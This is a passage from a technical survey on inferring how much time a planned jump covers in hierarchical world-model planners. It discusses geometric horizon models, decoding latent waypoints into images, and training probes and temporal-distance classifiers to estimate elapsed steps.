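The 24-jump plan lasts longer on average than the five-jump plan for the same maze, but its duration is less than half as uncertain. Many short jumps therefore give a more predictable span than a few long ones, as long as the model's errors don't build up over the longer chain.

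### Switching between policies

Thakoor and colleagues showed how to chain jumps made by different policies. They define a geometric switching policy, which follows a first policy, moves on to a second with probability $\alpha$ after each step, later moves on to a third in the same way, and so on. In the language of options, each policy in the chain is an option with a constant stopping probability. (The options literature writes that probability as $\beta(s)$, whereas $\beta$ here is a probability of continuing.)

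Two events can now end a jump. The agent may switch policies, with probability $\alpha$ per step, or the clock may stop, which the planner's overall discount factor $\gamma$ makes happen with probability $1-\gamma$. The jump continues only if neither occurs, so

$$\beta = \gamma\,(1-\alpha).$$

With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a policy that switches with probability $\alpha$ per step runs for 100 steps on average. The jump uses $\beta = 0.98505$, so the sampled waypoint is on average only $1/0.01495 \approx 67$ steps ahead. The difference remains even among jumps that end with a switch. Discounting is more likely to end a long run before its switch, so the runs that reach their switch are shorter than average.

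Without halting, a policy would run for $1/\alpha$ steps on average, where $\alpha = 1 - \beta/\gamma$. In the maze settings $\gamma$ is 0.999, so the correction is small. A jump with a mean of 50 steps corresponds to a run of about 53, and one with a mean of 100 to a run of 111. In the cube tasks $\gamma$ is 0.99, and jumps with a mean of 20 steps correspond to runs of about 25.

Both events also matter to how the planner scores a plan. It samples a chain of waypoints, looks up the reward at each, and adds up the rewards with a weight on each. Let $q_k = (1-\gamma)/(1-\beta_k)$ be the probability that the $k$-th jump ends because the clock stops, so that $1-q_k$ is the probability that it ends with a switch. The reward at the $k$-th waypoint then has the weight

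$$w_k = (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_{k-1})\,q_k,$$

which is the probability that every earlier jump ends with a switch and the $k$-th ends with the clock. In the example, a jump ends with the clock about one time in three and with a switch about two times in three. Thakoor and colleagues used one value of $\alpha$ throughout a plan, and Farebrother and colleagues extended the formula to a different value for each policy. They set these values by hand before planning, which leaves the search to choose only the policies and the first action.

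### A plan with no hard end

The last policy in the chain has $\alpha = 0$, so the agent would follow it for the rest of the episode and the plan would never be complete. But we can still estimate when the last policy would take over. In the five-jump maze plan, this would happen after the first four policies had run for a total of about 327 steps on average.

The whole chain of policies is itself a policy with its own successor measure at discount $\gamma$, so the score's average look-ahead is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps no matter how many policies the chain contains. At $\gamma = 0.995$, that is 200 steps whether the plan has two policies or ten. Extra policies give the plan more places to change course without extending its look-ahead. Limiting the number of jumps would therefore not shorten the look-ahead. Lowering $\gamma$ would shorten the average but still leave some weight on every later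 step.

In the published settings, the last jump is shorter than this theory requires. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it should have a mean of 1,000 steps, but the maze plans use 200, or 25 with hierarchical policies. This is probably because training covered discount factors only up to 0.996, which corresponds to a mean of 250 steps. A last jump with a mean of 1,000 steps would raise the mean total span of the five-jump maze plan from 500 to 1,300 steps.

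### How well the planner works

Thakoor and colleagues tested chains of two policies on a simulated four-legged robot that could walk in four directions, with jumps averaging 5 and 10 steps. Choosing the best single policy at each moment solved about half the tasks, and planning over chains of two solved nearly all.

Farebrother and colleagues used longer chains and longer jumps on OGBench, a benchmark in which a four-legged robot crosses mazes and a robot arm rearranges cubes. A policy that imitates recorded behaviour solved 9% of three-cube tasks alone and 92% when the planner chained it through intermediate goals. In the largest maze, planning raised the best type of policy's success rate from 42% to 79%, but the three weakest types stayed at 3% or below even with planning. Across the long tasks, the planner succeeded about three times as often as one that searched over single actions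 with a comparable one-step model.

In the main experiments, the agent replanned at every step, so it never carried out a plan as sampled. When it replanned every five steps, most results changed little, though one type of policy's success rate fell from 39% to zero on the four-cube tasks. The success rates are good evidence that the model ranks plans usefully, but they don't test whether a waypoint with a nominal mean of 100 steps is about 100 steps away.

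### What the halting clock leaves out

Farebrother and colleagues note in a footnote that the halting interpretation preserves occupancies and expected totals, but not statistics of whole trajectories. For example, if the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted total is always 100. If it instead collects undiscounted rewards until the clock stops, its total is $T$, which also averages 100 but has a standard deviation of 99.5.

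The time of first arrival is a statistic of a whole trajectory too. At $\beta = 0.99$, a brief visit to a state that is certain to occur at step 70 adds as much to the successor measure as a visit at step 1 with probability one half, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. A perfect model of the successor measure at 0.99 would therefore give that state the same probability in both cases. At $\beta = 0.98$, the visit at step 70 adds only about half as much as the possible visit at step 1, because $0.98^{69} \approx 0.25$. A model that covers several values of $\beta$ therefore contains timing information that a model with a single value lacks.

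### Inferring the time from the sampled state

The sampled state can still be evidence about $T$. Before we look at it, $T$ has the geometric distribution. Once we know that the jump ended in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T = k \mid S_T = s) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\beta^{k-1}\,P(S_k = s)}{m^{\pi}_{\beta}(s \mid s_0, a_0)} \;\propto\; (1-\beta)\,\beta^{k-1}\,P(S_k = s).$$

How much this narrows the estimate depends on the policy. If a robot walks steadily down a corridor and passes a door only at step 40, a sample at the door means that $T = 40$, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the robot instead stops at the door for good, every $k$ from 40 upwards is possible. With $\beta = 0.99$, the expected value of $T$ is then $40 + 99 = 139$ steps, most of which the robot spends standing still. For a policy that stops when it reaches its goal, the more useful figure is usually the time of first arrival,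 which in this example is the smallest $k$ with nonzero posterior probability.

The formula requires $P(S_k = s)$ for each $k$, but the geometric horizon model gives only the weighted sum over all $k$. The individual probabilities could come from a one-step model run $k$ times, a model that takes $k$ as an input, or many simulator runs. Using a one-step model brings back the accumulating errors that jumps were meant to avoid. Thakoor and colleagues compared chained one-step predictions with their geometric models and found the chained predictions' errors too large for long-horizon planning.

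Given the waypoints and the action taken at each, the jump lengths in a chain are independent, and the expected total length is the sum of the expected lengths of the jumps.

The average of $T$, though not its full distribution, can be had without a second model. Differentiating the definition of the successor measure with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S_T = s] = \frac{1}{1-\beta} + \beta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\ln m^{\pi}_{\beta}(s \mid s_0, a_0).$$

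The estimate starts from the ordinary mean and rises if the state becomes more likely as the horizon grows. For the corridor, the formula gives exactly 40. The formula requires a model that takes $\beta$ as an input, like Farebrother and colleagues' model, and can compute a given state's probability density, like one of Janner and colleagues' two versions. Neither group tried this formula. Small errors in a learned density could produce large errors in its derivative.

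Thakoor and colleagues' model may contain a more direct trace of $T$. It generates each prediction from the starting state, the action and one random number. They found a single number sufficient because the robot's environment is deterministic, so the number mainly has to represent the random horizon. If larger values consistently went with later states, someone could use recordings of known length to work out how many steps each value corresponds to.

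## Decoding latent states back into observations

The posterior formula above estimates a jump's duration from the state in which the jump ended. A person can try to estimate it by looking at a picture of the predicted state. A decoder can produce that picture. It is a neural network that takes a latent state and outputs an observation, usually an image.

Many recent planners have no decoder. Their world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the latent state of a future observation rather than its pixels. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes the lack of a decoder as a deliberate feature that makes these models difficult to interpret. Anyone who wants images from such a planner has to add a decoder afterwards.

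### From a waypoint to a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the world model and encode a large set of recorded observations, which gives pairs of an observation $o_t$ and its latent state $z_t$.
2. Train a decoder $D$ to make $D(z_t)$ as close as possible to $o_t$, for example by minimising the average of $\|D(z_t) - o_t\|^2$ over all pixels.
3. Run the planner and apply $D$ to each waypoint $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$ of the chosen plan.
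4. Compare each decoded frame with the one before it, starting from the current camera image, and estimate the time that separates them. The estimates add up to the plan's span.

A decoder's reconstructions are not a reliable guide to what the latent state contains until the decoder has finished training. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows how reconstructions of single held-out images grow steadily more accurate as a small decoder trains on frozen latents from LeWorldModel. A blurred reconstruction may therefore come from a half-trained decoder even when the latent state contains the detail.

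The difficult part is step 4, and three sorts of evidence can help with it.

The best indicator of elapsed time is a clock or counter in view. If the camera image shows 12:04:10 on a wall clock and the decoded waypoint shows 12:04:18, the jump covers eight seconds. A second hand alone can't distinguish eight seconds from 68. A process that runs one way at a steady rate, such as a tank filling with water, works equally well. A clock might also improve the model's representation of time, because HWM could predict the next waypoint better if its macro-actions reflected how long their chunks lasted. However, a few digits may contribute too little to the loss to matter. If the macro-action conveys nothing about duration, the model has no way to determine which reading to predict, and the decoded digits will probably be a blur of several readings.

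When there is no clock, one can estimate how long a jump takes by searching time-stamped recordings for a frame that resembles its start and a later frame, in the same recording, that resembles its end, and then subtracting the timestamps. Many such pairs give a distribution of durations, which includes the pauses and detours typical of the recorded behaviour. The method needs recordings that pass through both states, but planners are useful partly because they can connect states that no recording connects. It also measures how long the recorded behaviour took, which may differ from how long the agent would take. In the two-room task of Du and colleagues, the agent often needed fewer steps than the recorded behaviour, so matched recordings would have overestimated its time. Latent states can be matched without decoding them, but decoding them into pictures lets a person check whether the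 matches make sense.

The remaining method divides displacement by a plausible speed. If an object lies a distance $d$ from its previous position, and objects of that sort move at speeds between $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$, then

$$\frac{d}{v_{\max}} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{d}{v_{\min}}.$$

Suppose a decoded waypoint shows a robot's gripper 30 cm from its current position, and the gripper moves at 5 to 20 cm a second. Getting there would take between 30/20 = 1.5 and 30/5 = 6 seconds. An error of 3 cm in the decoded position would widen that range only slightly, to 1.35 to 6.6 seconds, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the speed. If the displacement were 2 cm, the same error would be larger than the displacement itself, and the estimate would be useless.

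The minimum of 1.5 seconds is more reliable than the maximum of 6 seconds. A straight line is the shortest path the gripper can have taken, so the minimum is correct as long as the gripper's top speed really is 20 cm a second. The maximum depends on the assumption that the gripper moved in a straight line and never stopped.

In some simulated tasks, the agent's speed is known. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with up to four levels, each predicting in its own latent space. In one of its test environments, the agent is a dot that moves 2.5 pixels per step through four rooms, so a displacement of 50 pixels takes at least 20 steps. But the doors between rooms may be open or closed, and the route changes between episodes. Two points 20 pixels apart on either side of a wall would be 8 steps apart in a straight line, but 80 steps apart if the only open route is 200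 pixels long.

### The same frames after different durations

A pair of frames may not determine how much time passed between them. A robot arm can carry a cup across a table in two seconds, or stop halfway for ten seconds and then carry on, and the first and last frames are the same. If a robot patrols a building and returns to its charger, its displacement is zero, so a duration estimated from displacement would also be zero.

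A perfect decoder wouldn't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the images. At best the two frames reveal the states $s$ and $s'$ at either end of the jump. The semi-Markov kernel then gives the distribution of the duration that remains:

$$p(\tau \mid s, s', o) = \frac{p(s', \tau \mid s, o)}{\sum_{k} p(s', k \mid s, o)}.$$

If the arm takes two seconds in 90% of cases and twelve seconds in the rest, the mean is three seconds, a duration that never occurs. Better images of the cup would not show whether the arm takes two seconds or twelve.

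Detours are common in the tasks people build hierarchical planners for. To move a cup, an arm may first have to reach away from the goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports a relevant experiment, though it tested planning, not timing. Replacing HWM's learned macro-actions for the robot arm with the gripper's net displacement over each chunk of actions lowered the plans' cosine similarity to an expert's movements from 0.88 to 0.80. The paper suggests this is probably because a single displacement collapses a long, indirect movement. Estimating duration by dividing displacement by speed discards the same information.

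### Frames between the waypoints

Intermediate frames can reveal a detour or a pause. Suppose the gripper in the earlier example lifts the cup 20 cm, carries it 30 cm sideways and lowers it 20 cm. The first and last frames show a displacement of 30 cm, but the intermediate frames show a path of 70 cm. At 5 to 20 cm a second, the estimated duration rises from 1.5–6 seconds to 3.5–14 seconds. A pause appears as a run of nearly identical frames.

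Small errors in the decoded positions can add up along a path. If the decoded position of a stationary gripper is randomly off by about half a centimetre in each of two directions, independently in each frame, the gripper appears to travel about 89 cm over 100 frames. Smoothing the positions first, or measuring between frames further apart, reduces the problem.

A one-step model always predicts intermediate states, but if each step lasts a fixed time, counting the steps gives the plan's time span without any decoding. Decoding the intermediate states is most useful when the steps have no fixed length in seconds, as with HWM's low-level model for the arm, which was trained at many frame rates.

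A jump has no intermediate states to decode, because the model computes the waypoint in a single pass from the starting state and the macro-action. If a list of primitive actions defines the jump, as in the model of Du and colleagues, running those actions one at a time can produce the missing states. HWM's search produces macro-actions with no such list. Its low-level planner can find a route to the waypoint, and decoding the states along it would show one way of getting there. But the route's duration would come from the planner's settings, since in Push-T the planner always looks 25 environment steps ahead.

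A decoder can also invent the missing frames. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), the world model predicts one latent state for every four video frames, and a diffusion decoder, which generates images by gradually removing noise, fills in the three frames between consecutive predictions. This turns five predictions a second into video at 20 frames a second, though the paper acknowledges that the decoder "imagines unseen motion". The video has the right duration because the gap between predictions is constant. If this sort of decoder were applied to waypoints with unknown gaps, it would insert three frames whether a gap lasted 0.2 seconds or 4 seconds, so the frame count would reflect the decoder's settings rather than the time elapsed.

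*The Pulse of Motion* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current video models produce movement that looks natural but has no consistent real-world speed, so smooth motion in a generated video isn't evidence of correct timing. The paper attributes the inconsistent speed to training on videos of very different speeds forced into standard frame rates. Its remedy is a network called Visual Chronometer, which estimates from the motion in a video how many of its frames correspond to a second of physical time. If it estimated 12 frames a second for a 48-frame clip, the events in the clip would last four seconds, even if a player showed them in two. The method might also work on decoded plans, but it requires continuous video, and a jumpy plan decodes to only a few stills.

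### Encoded latents and predicted latents

The account so far assumes that the decoded frames accurately show the predicted states. This is a substantial assumption, because step 2 trains the decoder on latents that the encoder computed from real images, while step 3 applies it to latents that the predictor computed from other latents. The two kinds of latents may differ systematically. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to train a frame decoder on the encoder's output for robot videos and then apply it "off-the-shelf" to the predictor's output, without having trained it on any such output.

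Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, measured how much of the error in a decoded prediction comes from the predictor. Their decoder outputs physical quantities such as positions and angles instead of an image, which makes errors easy to score. They trained it only on encoded observations from LeWorldModel and then froze it. On new recordings they applied it twice at each step, once to the encoding of the actual next image and once to the latent that the model had predicted for that image:

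$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(E(o_{t+1})),\, s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the true physical state and $d$ is the squared error divided by the variance of each quantity, so always guessing the average would score about 1. The difference $E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}$ is the error that the predictor adds. Before any further training, the released models had these errors:

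| Environment | Error from encoded latents | Error from predicted latents | Share added by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.00003 | 0.0102 | 99.7% |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 0.0026 | 0.0033 | 22% |
| OGBench-Cube (moving a cube) | 0.2442 | 0.2449 | 0.3% |

In TwoRoom, the decoder recovers the state almost perfectly from real images, so an error in a decoded prediction nearly always comes from the predictor. In the cube task, the decoded state is off by about half a standard deviation even when the latent comes from the real image, so a decoded frame could not reveal a modest prediction error. Anyone who plans to read durations from decoded frames could first measure the decoder's error on real images, which takes little work.

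Cheung and He also checked whether the decoder was failing on unfamiliar inputs. They compared the error added by the predictor with the distance between the predicted and true latents, which does not involve the decoder. Across 15 fine-tuned versions of the Push-T model, the averages of the two measures had a correlation of 0.85. For individual predictions, the correlation was near zero in both Push-T and the cube task. A latent far from the true one can decode to nearly the right positions while a closer one decodes badly. The check therefore supports comparisons between models, but not conclusions about any particular waypoint.

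All these figures are for predictions one step ahead, but a jump may cover many more steps. Cheung and He name measurement over longer rollouts as the most promising next experiment. They also found larger errors where training data were sparse, mostly near the edges of the Push-T workspace, so waypoints there deserve extra caution.

A plausible decoded image is weak evidence that the model predicted well, because a decoder trained on real frames tends to output something like a real frame whatever latent it receives. A decoder trained on squared pixel error, like that of *V-JEPA 2*, blurs the details that the latent leaves uncertain, because an average of the possible images gives the smallest error. A diffusion decoder draws one sharp possibility, which hides the uncertainty. The last frame of a plan is especially unreliable evidence, because the search can make it match the goal while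 an earlier waypoint is badly off, as happened in Hi-LeWM.

Physical limits can expose some prediction errors that aren't visible in a decoded image. In the work of Zhang, Terver and colleagues, a jump at the lowest level always covers five environment steps, and each level above doubles that, so a third-level jump covers 20. The dot can't move more than 50 pixels in 20 steps, so a decoded waypoint that showed it 80 pixels away would have to be wrong. Because the true span of each jump is known, these plans would also be a good test of how accurate displacement estimates are in general.

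Training the decoder on predicted latents from the start avoids the mismatch. *Qantara* (2026) does this, and blocks the decoder's training signal from reaching the rest of the model, so adding the decoder changes nothing else. Its decoded predictions stay coherent over six steps, but fine details drift after a few, such as the block's angle in Push-T and the agent's position in Two-Room. The drift in position would directly distort a displacement estimate. A decoder trained this way can also learn to compensate for the predictor's habitual errors, which makes its images more accurate predictions of the future but less reliable evidence of what the latent state contains.

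### What HWM's decoders preserve

HWM's reconstructions come from decoders trained separately on frozen encoder features. The robot arm's decoder is a 12-layer transformer trained on the DROID videos, and Push-T uses a similar network. The pictures of waypoints in the paper are for readers and aren't used in planning or in training the world model. Diverse Maze has no image decoder, but a small network maps the latent state to the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, which are enough to estimate displacement.

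The arm experiments also varied the number of dimensions in a macro-action. With fewer dimensions, the predictions were less accurate and the reconstructed images blurrier, but the images often still showed coarse events, such as the gripper touching an object or the direction of a movement. Planning worked best with four dimensions, even though models with more dimensions produced sharper images.

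A blurred waypoint can still give an estimate of time if it shows a coarse event. If the gripper has closed around a cup, the jump must include reaching for the cup and grasping it, and recordings show how long those actions usually take. This may be safer than measuring distances in the image, because a movement towards the camera looks much shorter than it is. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists perceptual imprecision, such as errors in depth, among the main causes of HWM's failures on the real arm.

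In the planner of Zhang, Terver and colleagues, each level has its own latent space, unlike in HWM, and higher levels can lose entire objects. After training the world model, they trained a separate decoder for each level. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the images decoded from higher levels kept the robot's position and the maze's layout but lost the pose of the robot's legs. In the four-rooms environment, a second dot that wanders independently of the agent faded from the higher-level images. The dot jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. A lowest-level prediction covers five steps and seldom includes a jump, but a fourth-level prediction covers 40 steps and usually includes one, so the dot's position is hard to predict at that level and encoding it is of little use.

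This limits the cues available for timing. An observer who knew the robot's gait could measure time by counting strides, but leg positions are missing from the levels that plan furthest ahead, so only displacement is left to judge by. Higher levels did keep most of the detail in Push-T and the cube task, where everything in the scene changes at a similar rate.

### An earlier study of MuZero

The most detailed study of how decoded predictions deteriorate is *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), which examines what latent states contain in MuZero, the game-playing program that OptionZero extends. MuZero's model advances one action at a time, so the number of steps in its plans is known. The researchers trained it on five games: Go on a small board, Gomoku (five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained a decoder together with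 the rest of the model, on latents up to five steps ahead. They then applied the model to its own output for up to 20 steps and compared the decoded observations with the true ones.

The board games held up well. Decoded boards were accurate for small numbers of steps and had become blurry by step 20. The Atari games lost their small moving objects first:

| Game | With no prediction steps | As prediction steps increase |
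|---|---|---|
| Breakout | ball missing | paddle, bricks and score blur |
| Ms. Pacman | moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts and score blur |
| Pong | ball blurred | ball and score blur |

The decoded Atari images became much worse beyond the five steps used in training. Guei and colleagues reduced each frame to its two main directions of variation and plotted whole games. Atari frames decoded after five steps still followed the true course of play, but those decoded after running the model from the start of the game did not, whereas in the board games both did. Errors generally grew with the number of steps, and grew faster in Atari than in the board games. They levelled off in some games, including Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where this happened after about 100 steps. Decoding was also worse for situations from early in training, which the final model rarely encountered, than for familiar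 ones.

These results are discouraging for timing because the decoder lost track of both the ball and the score. A ball moving at a known speed and a score that only goes up are good evidence of elapsed time. A wall clock takes up a similarly small part of a camera image. MuZero is an old design by this field's standards, though, and the decoders in later models may do better on small objects.

Decoding showed that counting every step of a planned line can overstate the plan's length, because some of the moves could never take place. MuZero's search tree for Gomoku included moves onto occupied points and moves after one side had already won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry. The tree contained more positions beyond the end of the game when the end was near and when the search was larger.

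MuZero played well despite its inaccurate states. Guei and colleagues attribute this to the search, which averages many value estimates so that some errors cancel and others stay within bounds. Similarly, Cheung and He found that in Push-T, after the first round of fine-tuning, further reductions in prediction error had no measurable relation to planning success (a correlation of −0.01). A high success rate therefore does not show that a planner's decoded frames are accurate enough to measure how much time its plan covers.

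### Training a model to be decodable

The decoder in the MuZero study was part of the training objective, so it could change the latent states as well as display them, which might make the planner worse. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) had already tested this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* by adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero, which penalises differences between predicted and true observations, in two puzzle-like games and three simulated control tasks. Performance was "relatively unchanged", and they concluded that the loss makes the model more faithful to the environment. Performance also began to improve sooner in all but one of the tasks. In the task of swinging up a double pendulum, a version of MuZero that used search only to compute its training targets earned reward with the reconstruction loss and none without it.

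The results of Guei and colleagues support the same conclusion. With a decoder, MuZero played slightly better in both board games and scored higher in Ms. Pacman, somewhat lower in Breakout and about the same in Pong. They had to weight the reconstruction loss heavily to get usable Atari images. In Breakout, weights of 15 or less gave mostly incorrect pictures and weights of 25 or more gave much better ones, with no clear trend in playing strength. Developers can therefore partly choose, in training, how much a person can read from a decoded plan, and in these experiments making plans more readable did little harm to play.

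The result may not transfer to JEPAs with several levels. In the four-legged robot's maze, Zhang, Terver and colleagues found that planning improved when they measured distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space, which omits the leg positions. A loss that forced every level to reproduce the full image would put the leg positions back into that space. A reconstruction loss also doesn't directly teach a jumpy model about time. It penalises errors in the picture at the end of a jump, so it penalises a wrong duration only if the error shows in that picture.

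## Training probes to read elapsed time from latent states

A researcher can train a probe to predict elapsed time instead of judging it from decoded pictures. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some quantity from the latent states of another model, which stays frozen. For timing, the probe takes two latent states and predicts the number of steps between them. The correct answers for training come from recordings, where a program can count the steps between any two moments.

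### Building the probe

The procedure is short:

1. Freeze the world model and encode the recorded trajectories.
2. Draw a starting moment $t$ and a gap $k$, and store the pair $(z_t, z_{t+k})$ with the label $k$. If the planner uses macro-actions, encode the actions between the two moments and store that vector too.
3. Train a small network to predict $k$ from each stored pair.
4. Apply the network to every jump of a plan, using the jump's starting state, the predicted waypoint and the macro-action that the search chose, and add up the predictions.

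Some planners already have the labels needed to train a probe. The training procedure of Du and colleagues draws a value of $k$ for every pair it uses, and that value can serve as the label. HWM's arm recordings have many frame rates, so their labels should be differences between timestamps, in seconds.

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) probed the model's latent states for positions, angles and velocities, but not for elapsed time. They used linear probes, which test whether a quantity can be computed as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers, and small neural networks, which can also detect nonlinear relationships. For the angle of the block in Push-T, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.90 with a linear probe and 0.99 with a neural network.

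Those probes read one latent at a time, but elapsed time depends on two. Linear probes are poorly suited to predicting it. Suppose a dot moves along a corridor at one pixel per step. A trip of 20 pixels takes 20 steps in either direction, but a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the two positions, and if that sum rises for trips to the right, it falls for trips to the left. A linear probe would work only if the latent contained something like a clock, a quantity that increases steadily whatever the agent does. A small nonlinear network is therefore the sensible default.

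The distance between the two latents is an even simpler predictor of elapsed time, and any probe should beat it. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's latent paths in Push-T became straighter during training, although nothing in the loss rewarded this. On a straight path at constant speed, distance is proportional to elapsed time. But their measure of straightness compares only the directions of successive changes, so a path with varying speed can score just as well.

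### One number or a distribution

The most obvious probe is a regression, which outputs a single number. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a network $d$ in this way on pairs of states from the same trajectory, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(d(s_i, s_j) - (j-i)\big)^2\right].$$

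A probe trained with squared error does best by predicting the average gap between two latents. Suppose gaps of 20 and 200 steps are equally common in the data for one pair of latents, perhaps because the agent sometimes stops on the way. The probe then predicts 110 steps, a duration that never occurs for that pair. It is wrong by 90 steps every time, and more data would not reduce this error.

Other losses on a single number don't fix this. Under absolute error, every prediction from 20 to 200 is equally good. If the probe predicts the logarithm of $k$ under squared error, its optimal prediction corresponds to the geometric mean, $\sqrt{20 \times 200} \approx 63$ steps. Adding geometric means also underestimates the total, since five such jumps take 550 steps on average but five times 63 is only 315.

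A classifier avoids the problem by giving a probability to each of several time bins. In the example, it would put half the probability in the bin that contains 20 and half in the bin that contains 200. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) replaced the regression of Hartikainen and colleagues with a classifier to simplify the task and make the predictions more accurate.

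Distributions with several peaks occur in practice. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict how many steps remain until a robot completes its task. In one example, a robot is about to push a peg into a socket, and the model predicts success within a few steps, but the robot lets go too early. The prediction then spreads into several peaks, from a quick recovery to much slower ones, and its mean could easily fall between two of them. The prediction narrows again once the robot has recovered.

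### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins work badly when most gaps are short and a few are very long. *Augmenting Bag-of-Words* (2015), a paper on recognising human activities, reports that five equal-width bins would put most of the intervals between events in the first bin and leave the others almost empty. It instead uses boundaries that put the same number of intervals in each bin.

Log-spaced bins grow by a constant factor. For gaps from 1 to 1,023 steps, ten bins that double in width (1, 2–3, 4–7, and so on up to 512–1,023) cover the range. Each bin fixes the duration to within a factor of two. Ten equal bins of about 100 steps would separate 850 from 950, which hardly matters, but would treat 3 and 90 as the same. One bin for every possible gap would keep all the detail but leave few training examples for each long gap.

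The bins in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) widen even faster. That system learned to represent video frames by classifying the gap between two frames of the same video as 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200. These bins were enough to learn useful features but are too coarse for timing a plan, because a correct answer of "21–200" leaves the duration uncertain by a factor of nearly ten.

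Classification also stops the longest gaps from dominating training. Under squared error, a 10% mistake on a 1,000-step gap adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as a 10% mistake on a 10-step gap. Dreamer, the agent presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), avoids this imbalance in reward prediction with a classifier over exponentially spaced bins. Its loss depends on the bins' probabilities, not the values the bins represent. When a value falls between two bin positions, Dreamer splits the target between them. With positions at 16 and 32 steps, for example, a gap of 20 could become a target of 75% on 16 and 25% on 32, which averages to 20.

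*Chronological Blindness* (2026), a benchmark that asks vision-language models to judge elapsed time, also scores errors on a logarithmic scale. Its six bins run from minutes to years. A model that did well on it might still be useless for timing a robot's jumps, because most of them last seconds and would fall into or below the lowest bin.

### How the data shape the answer

The probe learns how often each gap separated two such states in its training pairs. For a classifier, the ideal answer has the same form as the posterior for geometric jumps, with any distribution of gaps $p(k)$ in place of the geometric one:

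$$q(k \mid z, z') \;\propto\; p(k)\,P(z_{t+k} = z' \mid z_t = z).$$

The prediction depends on both $p(k)$, the distribution from which the researcher drew the gaps, and $P$, which describes how the agent in the recordings behaved.

The training gaps should follow the same distribution as the planner's jumps. For the geometric horizon models described earlier, the researcher can run the policy, draw $k$ from the same geometric distribution and train on the resulting pairs. The probe then learns the posterior over the halting time directly, without a second dynamics model. If the training gaps came from another distribution, the researcher can correct the probe's output by multiplying each probability by the ratio of the new $p(k)$ to the old one and rescaling. Suppose a probe trained on uniform gaps gives 20 and 200 steps a probability of 50% each. With $\beta = 0.99$, a gap of 200 is $0.99^{180}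 \approx 0.16$ times as likely as a gap of 20, so the probability of 20 steps rises to about 86%. A regression would output the mean, 110, which can't be corrected this way because the durations it averages can't be recovered from it.

The correct elapsed time also depends on the behaviour in the recordings. If an agent follows the same route at half the speed, the time between two states doubles, although the states stay the same. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares training a distance function on the policy's own trajectories with training it on random ones for the same task, and only the policy's own trajectories show how long that policy takes.

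Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrate how a prediction goes out of date. In a simple navigation task, they recorded an agent that deliberately visited five waypoints before heading for its goal. They trained a model to predict the steps remaining, froze it, and used its predictions as a reward for further practice. The agent soon learned nearly direct routes, and a predictor trained on the recorded detours would overestimate how long these new routes take. The same problem arises with planners, which search for behaviour that may be better than the recordings.

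Recordings also contain only successful trips, in which the second state did follow the first. Hartikainen and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. The shorter takes two steps but reaches the goal only with probability $p$, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck for good. The longer path always works. The learned distance for the shorter path is two steps, however small $p$ is. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, by Akella (2023), argues that minimising the expected number of steps assumes the agent always arrives, and can lead to very poor strategies when it doesn't.

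A probe trained this way will therefore give a duration even for an impossible jump. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) points out that the correct distance to an unreachable state is infinite, which an ordinary network cannot output. That system also predicts distances with a classifier over bins. A timing probe could have an extra bin for "no known route", trained on pairs of states from different recordings, but in some of those pairs the second state would be reachable from the first.

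Finally, no training gap can be longer than the recording it comes from. Hartikainen and colleagues note that this biases their distances towards zero. They did not find this a serious problem, but it could be one for long plans. The cube recordings that Maes and colleagues used last 200 steps each, so a probe trained on them gets no examples of longer gaps, even if it later has to time a jump of 500 steps.

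### Typical time and shortest time

A planner's user may want to know how long a jump usually takes or how quickly an agent could make it. Reinforcement learning has methods for estimating both quantities, which are usually called temporal distances. Most of these methods are designed to guide agents towards goals, so success at guiding them is only indirect evidence that the time estimates are accurate.

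The distance used by Hartikainen and colleagues is the average time a particular policy takes to get from one state to another, given that it arrives. Using this distance, a robot hand learned in eight hours to turn a valve from camera images.

Hejna, Gao and Sadigh (2023), in *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data*, start from almost exactly the probe described above, a classifier that predicts $k$ from a state and a later goal in the same recording. They then turn its distribution into an estimate of the shortest time. Taking the smallest $k$ with nonzero probability would be fragile, since a network may give a little probability to gaps that never occur. They use a soft minimum instead,

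$$\hat d(s, g) = -\alpha \ln \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[e^{-k/\alpha}\right],$$

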